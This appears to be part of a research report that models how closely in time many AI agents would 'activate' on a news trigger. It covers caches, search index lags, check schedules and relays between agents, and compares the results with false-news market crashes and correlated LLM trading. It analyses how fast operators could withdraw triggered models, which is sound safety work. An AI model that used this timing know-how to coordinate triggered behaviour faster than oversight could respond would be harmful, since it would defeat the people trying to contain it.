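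The employee concluded that an old cached copy was the most likely cause. If so, several Claude models were probably reading the same copy from a shared cache. But the employee never saw the copy, and if the later attempts were in the same conversation, the models could have taken the old figure from the earlier answers.

Google's *URL context* says that Gemini's tool for opening web pages first looks for a stored copy in an internal index and fetches the page live only if there isn't one, "for example, if it's a very new page". Google doesn't say how long it keeps stored copies, and Google Cloud's own *URL context* documentation warns that they may be out of date.

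Because Gemini checks the index before fetching a page live, it can fetch an article that went up two minutes ago if the article isn't in the index yet. The newspaper's front page has been in the index for years, so Gemini may get an old copy that doesn't link to the article.

| Product | Default | Stated lifetime of stored copies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Agents API | Live search | None |
| ChatGPT with offline search | Stored pages only | None |
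| Codex (June 2026) | Stored pages only | None |
| Claude Code's page fetcher | A stored copy if it has one | 15 minutes |
| Anthropic's web fetch tool for developers | A stored copy is allowed | None |
| Gemini's URL tool | A stored copy first, then a live fetch | None |

### Why sharing a cache matters

Suppose 1,000 agents continually check a front page through caches with a lifetime of L minutes, and the newspaper adds the report at 12:00. A cached copy at that moment is equally likely to be any age from zero to L. The delay D before the cache serves the report is therefore also equally likely to be anything from zero to L, with an average of L/2, as with the wait for a crawler's next visit.

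The variance of D, a measure of how far it tends to fall from its average, is the average of D² minus the square of the average:

variance = L²/3 − (L/2)² = L²/12

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, or about 0.29L. For a 15-minute lifetime, the average delay is 7.5 minutes and the standard deviation is 4.3 minutes. For a one-day lifetime, they are 12 hours and 6.9 hours.

These figures hold for any single cache, but their effect on a group of agents depends on whether the agents share one. If each agent has its own cache and the copies' ages are unrelated, the delays vary between agents with variance L²/12, which adds to any spread from other causes. If all the agents share one cache, they all have the same delay, so the cache adds no spread between them. The variance then measures only an observer's uncertainty about when the copy will expire.

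With a 15-minute lifetime, the two arrangements give these results:

| Time | Agents that have seen the report, with private caches | With one shared cache |
|---|---|---|
| 12:05 | About 333 | A 33% chance of all 1,000, otherwise none |
| 12:10 | About 667 | A 67% chance of all 1,000, otherwise none |
| 12:15 | All 1,000 | All 1,000 |

The average number of exposed agents is the same in each row. But if the agents have private caches, an operator who noticed the first few activations at 12:05 could still protect most of them, if there were a way to stop them at once. With a shared cache, either no agent has activated yet or every agent has already had the chance to.

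Many real arrangements, such as a separate cache in each region, probably lie between one shared cache and a private cache for every agent. With k caches that each serve the same number of agents, the expected variance between agents is (1 − 1/k) × L²/12. Four caches therefore give three-quarters of the variance of fully private ones. Variance is a poor guide to the size of bursts, though, because with four caches the agents would still see the report in four groups of 250, each at a single moment.

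Delays also add up when one cache fills from another. Suppose a delivery network keeps a front page for 5 minutes and a fetch tool keeps its copy for 15. The tool may save a copy that is already almost 5 minutes old, so the longest delay is 20 minutes and the average is 10. If the agents share the network's copy but have separate fetch caches, only the 15-minute caches make them get the news at different times.

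### How often an agent gets a stored copy

An agent with a private cache gets an old copy of a page only if it opened the same page recently. A copy saved for 15 minutes has always expired by the next run of an hourly task, so the cache doesn't delay that task. A Claude Code session that checks a front page every 10 minutes gets the saved copy at every second check. It fetches a new version only every 20 minutes, so its average wait for a new headline doubles from 5 minutes to 10.

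A shared cache affects far more agents, because one agent can receive a copy that another agent's request created. If requests for a page arrive at random times, r per minute on average, a cache serves about rL requests from each copy before one more request makes it fetch the page again. The share of requests that get a stored copy is therefore

rL / (1 + rL)

If 100 agents each open a newspaper's front page once an hour on average, at random times, and each has its own 15-minute cache, 20% of their requests return a stored copy. If they all use one shared 15-minute cache, the figure is 96%. Shared caches serve popular pages from storage most often, and the front page is likely to be popular during a major event.

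### Pages that no cache holds yet

Caches delay news mainly on pages whose address stays the same while the content changes, such as front pages, live blogs and encyclopedia articles about the people involved. A new article has a new address, so a live fetch tool can't have cached a copy before it was published. Searches about the event are often new too. Nobody would have had reason to search for "port closed after earthquake" the day before, so no results stored then would match the query.

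But an agent still has to find the new article's address. Anthropic's fetch tool for developers can open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in a user's message, a search result or a page it fetched earlier. An agent that finds articles through a front page will miss the new one while the cached copy of that page is out of date. An agent that searches can find the address as soon as the article is in the search index. Claude Code's search tool, for example, returns titles and addresses from Anthropic's search service, so an agent can read a new headline there while its fetch cache still holds the previous front page.

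A search restricted to stored pages can't return a new article until the search provider indexes it, even if the user gives the agent the exact address. OpenAI lists newness as one of the common reasons a page is missing from ChatGPT's offline search. It suggests that users paste the text or upload the source, which gives the agent the news immediately.

The delay in a cached-only search therefore depends less on a cache lifetime than on how soon the provider's crawler finds the article, as with any search index. Agents that use the same store would share most of this delay, so a company that switched all its agents to cached search would probably delay their exposure to the news without spreading it out over time.

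### Stored results for repeated queries

A query cache saves the results of a search and returns them when the same query comes in again. Researchers are interested in these caches because agents repeat queries, and searches take time and cost money. No documentation found so far shows whether the large chatbots use them for web search, so the evidence comes from experiments.

*Cortex* (2025), which proposes a cache for agents, reports that a few popular queries account for much of the demand in search and coding tasks, and that repeats come in bursts. But a simple cache that requires an exact match treats a reworded question as new. When Busch-Geertsema and colleagues asked the same questions fifty times, Perplexity usually sent an identical query each time and ChatGPT almost never did. An exact-match cache would therefore catch many of Perplexity's repeats and few of ChatGPT's.

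*Cortex* instead matches queries by meaning, which would let many more agents share a result but could also spread an old result further. A cache might treat "Is the port open?" and "Has the port closed?" as the same question, and answer a query made after the earthquake with results from before it. *Cortex* checks that a match is correct, but a result can fit the question and still be out of date.

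*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) tested caches on records of real use and provides the most realistic hit rates. In a question-answering service, a 10-minute cache of search results removed 35.2% of redundant searches and cut total search time by 19.3%. In an agent similar to OpenClaw, a 10-minute cache of fetched pages removed 11.65% of redundant fetches and cut fetching time by 16.5%.

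The percentages of redundant calls are not shares of all calls, but the time saved suggests that roughly a fifth of all searches would have received stored results, if the searches that the cache replaced took about as long as the others. The rest would have gone to the search provider. A 10-minute query cache would then have delayed news in only a minority of that service's searches, and by no more than 10 minutes.

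*Semantics Delivery Network* (2026) found much more repetition, but within single tasks. It studied a search agent built on a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, that looked up passages in a fixed copy of Wikipedia. After the first query in a task, 30.5% of queries were exact repeats of earlier ones. With those repeats removed, 32–55% of the passages a query returned had already come up in the same task. In a simulation, a 1.34-megabyte cache could serve 73.8% of the requests for passages, and one ten times as large could serve 87.6%. Reuse within a task was higher, at 63–79%, on a more realistic collection of web pages.

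These results suggest how an agent could miss an event reported during its task. If it searches just before a report enters the index and repeats the query a few minutes later, a cache would return the old results. Other agents would have started their tasks at different times, so the delay would mostly affect that agent alone. The results don't show how often separate agents ask the same thing, and they come from a fixed copy of Wikipedia, which contains no breaking news.

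Better caching rules can raise the hit rate further. *ToolCaching* (2026) reports hit rates up to 11% higher than with simpler methods, though for agents' tool calls in general rather than news searches specifically.

A shared query cache could also delay news of an event that nobody had searched for before. People who feel an earthquake may ask about it before any report is in the index. The first search finds nothing useful, and the cache saves that result. For the next 10 minutes, every agent that sends the same query gets the saved result, even if the first report enters the index after one minute. Agents that search only once during that time miss the report. Agents that keep searching all find it when the saved result expires, whereas without the cache they would have found it at different times.

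## A model of how tightly activations would cluster

A simple model can combine these delays to estimate how close together in time many agents would activate. The model is new and untested. Some of its illustrative inputs come from documented product settings and others are guesses, so the results are better for comparing arrangements than for predicting how fast real agents would respond.

### The timing equation

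Suppose the clock starts when the first article about the event goes online. For each agent,

exposure time = index lag + cache delay + wait until the agent next looks

The index lag depends on the agent's search provider. The cache delay is zero if the agent gets a current copy. The wait is the time from when the report becomes available to the agent until the agent's next check or search. Engineers use the same quantity in other kinds of monitoring. *RASC* (2026), a paper on smart devices in buildings, defines "detection time" as the gap between a device's change of state and the next check. More frequent checks shorten that gap but put more load on the devices and the network.

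An agent may look and still miss the report or reject it. If there are N agents, and each has probability r of finding the report and accepting it, the expected number of activations by time t is

N × r × (share of agents with an exposure time of t or less)

The model assumes that an agent activates as soon as it accepts the report. Any pause before activation would add another common or private delay. The first examples use r = 1 to keep the arithmetic simple, which means that every agent that looks activates.

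### 100,000 agents and three search providers

Suppose 100,000 agents get their news through three search providers, A, B and C. Each agent checks the news every 30 minutes, the agents' timers started at unrelated moments, and caching adds no delay. When a story breaks, an agent's wait until its next check is then equally likely to be any length from 0 to 30 minutes.

| Provider | Agents | Index lag | Agents learn of the event after | Average |
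|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 10 minutes | 10–40 minutes | 25 minutes |
| B | 30,000 | 30 minutes | 30–60 minutes | 45 minutes |
| C | 20,000 | 120 minutes | 120–150 minutes | 135 minutes |

The average exposure time for the whole population is 0.5 × 25 + 0.3 × 45 + 0.2 × 135, or 53 minutes. To see what spreads the agents out, we can split the variance of their exposure times into two parts:

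total variance = average variance within the groups + variance between the groups' averages

Within each provider's group, only the wait differs from agent to agent. Its variance is 30²/12, or 75. The variance between groups is the weighted average of each group's squared distance from 53:

0.5 × (25 − 53)² + 0.3 × (45 − 53)² + 0.2 × (135 − 53)² = 1,756

The total variance is 1,831 square minutes, so the standard deviation is about 43 minutes. Differences between providers account for 96% of the variance, and differences between the agents' timers account for the other 4%.

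Provider C's agents make up a fifth of the population but contribute 73% of the total variance, because their average is far from the other agents' average. If C's lag were 30 minutes instead of 120, the standard deviation for the whole population would be 13 minutes.

If all 100,000 agents used provider A, they would learn of the event between 10 and 40 minutes after publication, and the standard deviation would fall to 8.7 minutes. Half-hourly checks at random times therefore do little to spread agents out, and most of the spread in the original example comes from the slow index.

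If the agents check only once a day, at random times, the wait until the next check becomes the main source of variance. The wait has a standard deviation of 6.9 hours, compared with about 7 hours for activation times across the whole population. The providers' lags are the same as before but now account for just 1% of the variance.

### Checks on the full hour

Now suppose every agent checks exactly on the hour, and the article goes online at 12:05. It enters A's index at 12:15 and B's at 12:35, so all 80,000 agents that use A or B find it at 13:00. It enters C's index at 14:05, so C's 20,000 agents find it at 15:00. All agents in a provider's group find the article at the same time, so the variance within groups is zero.

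If the article had gone online at 12:40, it would have reached B's index just after the 13:00 check, and the three groups would have moved at 13:00, 14:00 and 15:00. Because A's and B's lags differ by 20 minutes, those two groups move an hour apart for a third of possible publication times and together for the rest.

Real agents wouldn't all start in the same second, partly because simultaneous starts can overload the systems that run them. GitHub's *Run start delays in Actions* (2026) describes such an overload on the company's service for running developers' automated jobs. On 20 January 2026, a change in the load from scheduled jobs saturated a shared system. At the peak, this affected about 23% of runs, with an average delay of 11 minutes, and GitHub's coding agent had similar delays. Delays like these would spread a burst of starts at 13:00 over several minutes, but most agents would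 still learn of the event well before 14:00.

### Measures of clustering

The standard deviation is convenient for splitting up the causes of spread, but an operator can't tell from it how many agents will activate before anyone can respond. Three other measures are more useful for this.

- The activation window is the time within which a stated share of activations falls. For the middle 80%, it runs from the moment 10% of the activations have happened to the moment 90% have.
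- The peak share is the largest share of activations that falls within any one hour, or any one minute.
- The share reached by a deadline is the share of all agents that have activated by a given time, such as six hours after publication.

| Arrangement | Standard deviation | Middle 80% of activations | Busiest hour | Busiest minute | Reached within six hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three providers, random half-hourly checks | 43 minutes | 2 hours | 80% | 2.7% | 100% |
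| Provider A only, random half-hourly checks | 8.7 minutes | 24 minutes | 100% | 3.3% | 100% |
| Three providers, random daily checks | 7 hours | 19 hours | 4% | 0.07% | 22% |
| Three providers, checks on the full hour, article at 12:05 | 48 minutes | 2 hours | 80% | 80% | 100% |

The rows for random half-hourly checks and full-hour checks are almost the same except in the busiest minute, when full-hour checks produce 30 times as many activations. This difference matters only if the response is fast. An automatic system that withdrew a model within five minutes of the first activation would save most of the agents with random checks, but would be too late for the 80,000 that start at 13:00 with full-hour checks. A team that needs six hours would save no agents in either case. Of the four arrangements, only daily checks would let that team save many agents.

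### Agents that search on demand

Many agents have no schedule for checking the news and search only when a task requires it. Suppose an agent makes s searches a day at random times, and a share q of them return results that mention the event. After t days, it has made an average of qst searches that show the event. If the searches are independent, the probability that none has shown it is e^(−qst), so the probability of exposure is

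1 − e^(−qst)

The time t starts when the report enters the agent's search index. For an agent that makes 20 searches a day, the formula gives these results:

| Share of searches that show the event | Exposed within 6 hours | Exposed within 24 hours | Time until half of such agents are exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.5% | 33% | 42 hours |
| 10% | 39% | 86% | 8.3 hours |
| 50% | 92% | More than 99.9% | 1.7 hours |

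The share of an agent's searches that show the event depends on the agent's work and the size of the story. For an agent that fixes software, the share might be close to zero even when the event is enormous. For an agent that compares shipping prices after a port closes, it might be above 50%, since only one of the several pages the agent reads has to mention the closure.

Because these shares vary so much, a single average can be misleading. If half the agents have a share of 2% and the other half 50%, 51% of all agents are exposed within six hours. Using the average share of 26% for every agent would give 73%, and would also hide the fact that half the agents are exposed much faster than the rest.

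The share also grows as more outlets report the event. The formula still works if q is the average share over the period. If the share rises steadily from 0 to 50% during the first six hours, its average is 25%, and 71% of agents are exposed by the end instead of 92%.

On-demand searches spread agents out more than frequent scheduled checks do. With 20 searches a day and a share of 50%, the middle 80% of exposures are spread over 5.3 hours, even if all the agents use the same index. But 34% of the agents are exposed in the first hour, so a big story could still reach many of them before anyone responded.

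### Searches come in bursts

The formula assumes that searches are spread randomly through the day. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) examined 14.44 million requests that agents sent to a research search service over six months. It grouped them into 3.97 million sessions, averaging about 3.6 requests each. Within sessions, 89% of gaps between requests were shorter than a minute. The service searches fixed copies of the web, so these agents weren't following live news, but agents that do follow it could well search in similar bursts.

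Suppose 20 daily searches come in five bursts of four, and half of all searches would show the event. The simple formula, which ignores bursts, puts exposure within six hours at 92%. If all the searches in a burst concern the same subject, so that either all of them show the event or none do, exposure falls to 46%. If the searches within a burst are independent of one another, it falls to 69%. The true figure is probably between 46% and 69%, because agents often reword a query without changing its subject.

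### Which inputs have measurements

| Input | Value in the examples | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Index lags | 10, 30 and 120 minutes | Ten minutes is plausible for major news sites; the differences between providers are guesses |
| Providers' shares of the agents | 50%, 30% and 20% | Guess |
| Time between checks | 30 minutes or a day | Documented product settings |
| Searches a day | 20 | Guess |
| Share of searches that show the event | 2–50% | Guess |
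| Chance of finding and accepting the report | 100% at first, then 86.5% | Separate tests of different models |

The index lags matter most when agents check often, but the evidence for them is some of the weakest. Search Engine Land's *It can take hours to weeks for new content to be indexed* quotes John Mueller of Google as saying that indexing new content can take "several hours to several weeks", and adds that Google can index news sites within minutes. The differences between rival providers are a guess. If the three lags were 10, 12 and 15 minutes, the standard deviation would be 8.9 minutes, hardly more than if everyone used provider A. The two-hour window in the main example therefore depends almost entirely on a guess about the slowest provider.

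The intervals between checks are better documented, since they match OpenClaw's default and the limit that OpenAI sets for free accounts. But agents don't always keep to their schedules. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, the default check waits until the agent is idle. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) set Moltbook agents to run every 20 minutes for a week, but they completed about 400 sessions each instead of 504. The researchers had to restart some sessions by hand after server problems or rate limits.

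Twenty searches a day is probably too high for most chatbot users. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* also collected real conversations from 613 people, counting each prompt and its response as one turn. ChatGPT searched in 6.1% of its 690,754 turns and Claude in 2.6% of its 64,354. When products searched, the median number of queries ranged from two for Claude to four for Grok. At two to four queries per search turn, a ChatGPT user would need roughly 80 to 160 turns a day to produce 20 queries.

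The share of turns with a search is very uncertain. Claude searched the web on 83% of the study's 1,000 test prompts but in only 2.6% of real turns. The test used a recent model through its developer interface, while the real conversations include some from earlier, when chatbots searched less. An autonomous research agent could make far more than 20 searches in a single task.

Leaving out 15-minute caches makes little difference to the example with half-hourly checks. An agent's private copy would expire before its next check, and a shared copy would delay all of a provider's agents together. Older copies are riskier, since *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) estimates that half of the pages found for fast-changing topics change within about three hours.

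### Agents that succeed or fail together

In the earlier illustration, 865 of 1,000 agents found and accepted a report, so r = 0.865. For 100,000 agents, the expected number of activations is 86,500. If the agents succeed or fail independently, the standard deviation is 108, so the actual number will almost always be within a few hundred of 86,500.

If all the agents on a provider succeed or fail together, the expected number of activations is still 86,500, but the standard deviation is about 21,000. There is a 13.5% chance that none of A's 50,000 agents activates. An average success rate measured across many questions is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in a single event.

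Instructions that all of a product's agents share could cause such joint changes. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, the researchers copied the search instructions of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.3-chat, into another, o4-mini. o4-mini then searched for 478 of 1,000 test prompts, down from 634. A company that made a similar change to a deployed product would change how often all of its agents searched. In the example with 20 searches a day and a share of 50%, a reduction as large as o4-mini's would lower exposure within six hours from 92% to 85%.

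### Are checks really random?

The best evidence on whether agents' timers coincide comes from their four-hourly visits to Moltbook. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) measured how closely 220,461 comments clustered around one point in a four-hour cycle, on a scale from 0 (no point favoured) to 1 (all at the same point). The result was 0.03, so there was almost no shared four-hour rhythm.

This supports the assumption of random timing for four-hour schedules, but it can't rule out peaks on the hour, because four equal peaks an hour apart would cancel out on a four-hour clock and give a result of 0.

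GitHub's *Fuzzy Schedule Time Syntax Specification*, a draft standard for scheduled agents that work on software projects, is a response to developers' preference for round times. If a developer writes only "hourly", GitHub's software assigns a minute from 0 to 59 based on the task's name and location. This closely matches the model's assumption that checks happen at random times.

Run times for tasks marked "daily" are much less even. The software chooses from a list of 622 weighted slots, 300 of which fall between 10:05 and 12:54 Coordinated Universal Time. About 16% of daily tasks would run in each of those three hours, compared with 4% if they were spread evenly over the day. Daily checks can therefore produce noticeable bursts even when software picks the times.

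The model also assumes equal gaps between an agent's checks. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that 99 of the 100 most active persistent agents on Moltbook acted at irregular intervals, typically with a median gap under four minutes. Agents can post several times in one session, so these gaps don't measure the time between visits. But if checks come at random, the average wait doubles to 30 minutes, as it does with a randomly timed crawler. The standard deviation in the main example would rise from 43 minutes to 52. If all agents used provider A, it would rise from 8.7 minutes to 30, so irregular checks spread out activations much more when agents share an index.

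### Reports that agents reject at first

In the model so far, an agent that misses or rejects the report never activates. In practice, it may accept the report at its next check. If each half-hourly check has an independent 86.5% chance of success, 98% of agents succeed within two checks. Failed checks add less than five minutes to the average exposure time and raise the standard deviation from 43 to 45 minutes.

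Suppose instead that half of the agents accept the first report and the others accept only an official confirmation that comes three hours later. The confirmation passes through the same indexes, so it produces a second wave of activations with the same shape as the first. The middle 80% of activations then span 3.6 hours instead of two, and the busiest hour contains 40% of all activations instead of 80%.

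If every agent waited for the confirmation, all the activations would come three hours later but just as close together. Doubt spreads activations out only if agents differ in how much evidence they need.

### What relays would change

Agents that pass news to each other can reduce the differences between providers. The size of the reduction depends on how many agents each message reaches.

Relays on Moltbook seem weak by this measure. Eziz found that posts that received any comments had 5.57 direct replies on average, but each of those replies received only 0.15 replies of its own. If each agent that learned of an event told 0.15 others on average, the relays would soon die out, adding at most 18% to the number of agents that had found the news themselves. If each agent told more than one other, the news could keep spreading until most agents had it. Counting replies, like counting repeated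 phrases, misses agents that only read a message.

Reply times also vary widely. Only about 10% of the comments in Eziz's data received a reply within an hour, but half of the comments that ever received a reply got it within 4.6 seconds. *MoltGraph* (2026), another dataset from the site, reports much longer median reply times, from 7 minutes in a forum for announcements to 20 hours in one about cryptocurrency.

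A message board that every agent reads would have a far larger effect. Provider A's 50,000 agents check at random times, so one of them would find the article within a fraction of a second after it entered A's index. Suppose that agent immediately posts the news to a board that all 100,000 agents read at each half-hourly check. All of them would then learn of the event within the next 30 minutes, including C's agents, whose own search provider wouldn't have the article for almost two hours. The standard deviation would fall to 8.7 minutes, as if every agent used provider A, because the index lag of the fastest source would apply to everyone.

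### A few very late agents

Some agents will learn of an event much later than the rest, and an indexing fault can cause such delays even for articles from established news outlets. In November 2018, Google fixed a problem that had kept some publishers' articles out of its web search results for hours and sometimes days after indexing, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: We Fixed Web Indexing Issues With Google News Publishers* (2018). The following month, the same site's *Google News Publishers Continue To Have Indexing/Ranking Issues* (2018) quoted a publisher who still saw delays of one to two hours between publication and indexing.

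Suppose 2% of the 100,000 agents depend on an index that takes two days to add the report, and the others are divided among A, B and C as before. The standard deviation rises from 43 minutes to 6.7 hours, almost as high as with daily checks. But the middle 80% of activations still span about two hours, and 98,000 agents have activated within two and a half hours of publication. The activation window is therefore a much better guide than the standard deviation for an operator deciding how fast a response has to be.

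## Cases in which many machines acted on the same news

Trading firms connected their computers to the news long before language models could search the web. *Tweet Retreat* (Gandel, 2013) describes how Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters sold news in a form that trading software could read. Their systems tagged the words in an article and scored each word as good or bad. A trading program could then add up the scores and buy or sell before anyone had read the headline.

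Stock price data provide a timed record of how traders as a group reacted to a report, and no such record exists for AI agents. The three cases below all involve false reports, which makes the cause easier to isolate because there was no real event that traders could have learned about another way.

### United Airlines, September 2008

The parent company of United Airlines filed for bankruptcy in December 2002. A *Chicago Tribune* article about the filing was still in the online archive of a sister newspaper, Florida's *Sun-Sentinel*, when one person opened it at 1:00 a.m. on Sunday 7 September 2008. The newspapers' owner, Tribune, said in a statement that this single visit probably put the article on an automatic list of popular stories because so few people were reading the business section at that hour, according to domain-b's *Tribune blames Google for confusion over old UA report* (2008).

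*Update on United Airlines story* (Cohen, 2008) lists the times, in Eastern time, at which Google's crawler visited the site. The crawler fetched the business page at 1:17:35 and found no link to the article. It returned at 1:36:38, found the link, and fetched the article 19 seconds later. The article had no dateline, but the page showed the current date, so Google News indexed it as new. Three minutes later, a reader clicked through to it from Google News.

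The crawler returned to a regional newspaper's business page after 19 minutes, and the article was searchable within about three and a half minutes after the crawler found the link. Index lag is rarely measured to the second, as it was here. This is only one observation from 2008, but it fits the earlier estimate that news can enter an index within minutes if a crawler checks the source often.

The article stayed in the index for about 33 hours with no recorded effect on the share price. Markets were closed on Sunday, and Google News didn't show the story on its headline pages, so people could find it only by searching. On Monday morning a reporter at Income Securities Advisors, a research firm in Florida, typed "bankruptcy 2008" into Google News, according to The Register (2008). The firm supplied items to Bloomberg's terminals, which many traders watch all day. Carvalho, Klagge and Moench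 (2009) reconstructed what happened next in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*.

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:53 | The firm sends a summary to Bloomberg's service, with United at $11.85 a share |
| 10:57 | The price starts to fall sharply |
| 11:00 | The price reaches its low of $3.00 |
| 11:03 | A headline citing the article appears on Bloomberg News |
| 11:07 | The Nasdaq exchange halts trading, with the price already back at about $8 |
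| 11:16 | Bloomberg reports United's denial |
| 12:30 | Trading resumes at about $11.25 |

The firm's summary is the more likely cause of the fall. The Bloomberg News headline can't have started it, because the price had reached its low three minutes before the headline appeared.

Machines put the old article on the popular list, found it and gave it a new date. A person then searched for it and passed it on. It is less clear who sold the shares. Lei and Li, cited by Carvalho and colleagues, found that investors traded more often as the share price fell, though not in larger amounts, and used aggressive orders that took shares from several markets. Either trading programs or people in a hurry could have produced this pattern.

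A careful reader would have noticed that something was wrong, because the article gave United's share price as 97 cents when the shares were trading at about $12, and the readers' comments below it dated from 2002. Out-Law News reported Tribune's complaint that "no one who passed this story along actually bothered to read the story itself".

United's shares closed 11.2% below Friday's price, even though the denial was public before trading resumed. Carvalho and colleagues used the movements of the wider market, airline shares and oil to estimate what the price would have been without the false report, and United's shares didn't return to that level until the seventh day. Shares in four other large airlines, which the article wasn't about, fell by 26–32% at their lowest points that Monday and closed 2.5–5.3% down.

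### The Associated Press hack, April 2013

On 23 April 2013, hackers who had taken over the Associated Press's Twitter account falsely reported that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. The US Department of Justice later charged members of the Syrian Electronic Army, a group that claimed to support Syria's government, with a hacking conspiracy that included the false post.

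The post went out to nearly two million followers at 1:07:50 p.m. Between 1:08 and 1:10, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell about 1%, from 14,697 to 14,549, according to *Associated Press Twitter Account Suspended after Hacking* (Silverstein, 2013). The S&P 500, the index of large US companies, briefly lost $136.5 billion in value, according to Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*. The Dow had recovered by 1:13.

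Carrier Management (2013) noted that prices had already begun to recover by 1:11, when Dataminr, a company that scans tweets for investors, told its clients that hackers had probably taken over the account. The Associated Press (2013) issued a denial at 1:12. Some traders may have doubted the post from the start, since no other news outlet was reporting an explosion.

People disagree about whether machines began the selling. Rogow (2013), in *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading*, blamed a program that scanned trusted news sources for combinations of words such as "explosion" and "White House". But Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, told Gandel that high-frequency trading firms, which trade by computer in fractions of a second, did not react until 15 seconds after the post. Because a program that read the post directly would normally have reacted within milliseconds,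 Hunsader thought that people made the first trades and computers followed the falling prices.

The 15-second gap is good evidence against an immediate reaction by the fastest firms, but it doesn't rule out a slower program or one that received the post late. Regulators had not identified the firm that Rogow's explanation requires. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* argues that the speed of the event and the secrecy of the algorithms make its cause hard to establish.

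There is better evidence that machines made the fall worse. Many investors had placed stop-loss orders, which added to the selling because they sell automatically when a price drops to a set level. Trading firms also withdrew their offers to buy, so each sale lowered the price more. The stop-loss orders responded only to prices and needed no access to the news.

### The tariff headline, April 2025

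On 7 April 2025, shares were falling because of new US tariffs. At about 8:30 a.m., Fox News asked the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett whether Donald Trump would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett said the president would decide what he was going to decide. More than an hour and a half later, his answer became a false headline that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China.

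CNN's *How Actual ‘Fake News’ on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025) traced the headline's spread from its first post on X, at 10:11, by an account with about 1,000 followers. A minute later, traders were cheering on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange. At 10:13, an account with more than 800,000 followers copied the text. The television channel CNBC read the headline aloud by 10:15 and soon displayed it on screen. Reuters sent an alert at 10:19, citing CNBC.

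The value of US shares swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, according to NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market* (2025). The Dow went from a loss of 1,700 points to a gain of more than 800, then fell back to a loss of 629, according to NewsNation's *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets*. The White House took about 20 minutes to respond. PolitiFact reports that CNBC issued an on-air correction within about 20 minutes of first mentioning the false claim of a tariff pause.

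The headline may have been circulating before it was posted on X. The person behind the small account said that trading desks had started sending it out at 10:09, and CNBC's presenters were looking for an explanation after prices had already jumped. If the claim is right, a private channel between traders moved the market before the public post did. But nobody has confirmed the claim, and share prices were already recovering from their morning low, so something else could have caused the early part of the rise.

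None of these accounts identifies a trading program that acted on the headline. People took all the documented steps. Someone misread an interview, others copied the text, and journalists repeated it before finding its source. Trading programs probably took part in the swing, given how much of the market they handle, but this case offers little direct evidence about machines reading news.

This case is better evidence of how several reputable sources can depend on one mistake. By 10:19 an agent that checked the claim would have found it on both CNBC and Reuters. But Reuters (2025) acknowledged that it had drawn the story from a CNBC headline, and CNBC had broadcast what its staff later called unconfirmed information. Reuters did not formally withdraw its alert until 12:28. It was also the news outlet that OpenAI's models cited most in Yang's data, so a brief error there could reach many agents.

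### Why broadcast was faster than search

| Case | Channel that reached many traders at once | Largest move | Time until a public denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Airlines | Bloomberg's terminals | 76% fall in United's shares | 23 minutes |
| Associated Press | Its Twitter account | $136.5 billion fall in the S&P 500 | 4 minutes |
| Tariff headline | X, then CNBC and Reuters | $2.4 trillion swing in US shares | About 20 minutes |

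The United case shows the difference between searching for news and receiving it automatically. While the article was only in a search index, people found it when they happened to look. The share price began to collapse within four minutes of the article reaching the terminals. The terminals removed nearly all of one part of the timing equation, the wait until a trader next looked.

Agents that receive a live feed or email alerts resemble the traders at those terminals, while agents that search every half hour resemble the reporter in Florida, who found the story on his or her own schedule.

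Checking a source less often reduces agents' exposure to false reports more than to true ones. Suppose agents check a source every I minutes at unrelated times, and a false report stays up for T minutes before it is corrected. If T is shorter than I, a share T/I of the agents will see the uncorrected report. A report that stayed up for 20 minutes would reach 67% of agents that check every half hour, but 1.4% of those that check daily. For a report that stayed up for four minutes, the shares would be 13% and 0.3%.

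A true report of a trigger event has no such limit, because it stays online and more outlets repeat it. Caches and search indexes can also keep a false report available after its publisher corrects it, so the real shares could be higher.

### How alike language models trade

The market cases involve people and fairly simple programs. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the traders are language models. They gave seven models 64 invented market situations, which varied in the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. Each model responded to each situation five times, and the researchers averaged the responses.

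If a share costs $100 and is worth $120, every competent trader should buy, so their agreement isn't worrying. Ross and colleagues therefore estimated how strongly each model reacted to the gap between price and value, and subtracted that reaction from its trades. They then measured whether the remainders, called residuals, moved together across the 64 situations.

This matters because independent residuals cancel out in a large group and correlated ones do not. Let σ² be the variance of one agent's residual, ρ the average correlation between two agents' residuals, and N the number of agents. Then

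variance of the average residual = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as the group grows, but the second stays the same. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and ρσ² at 0.010, which implies an average correlation of almost 0.5. With 100 agents, the formula gives a variance of about 0.0101. If the agents were independent, the variance would be 0.0002, roughly a fiftieth as much.

More capable models were more alike. Ross and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and with ratings based on which chatbot answers people prefer. They predicted the correlation between each pair of models from the pair's average capability and whether both models came from the same company. Together, these two factors explained 58% of the variation between pairs when capability was measured by test scores and 47.5% when it was measured by ratings. Capability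 was a significant predictor on both measures, but sharing a company was not.

One possible explanation is that better models, trained on overlapping data, learn to detect the same features of a situation. Another is that training on human preferences pushes them towards the same kinds of response. Ross and colleagues did not test either explanation.

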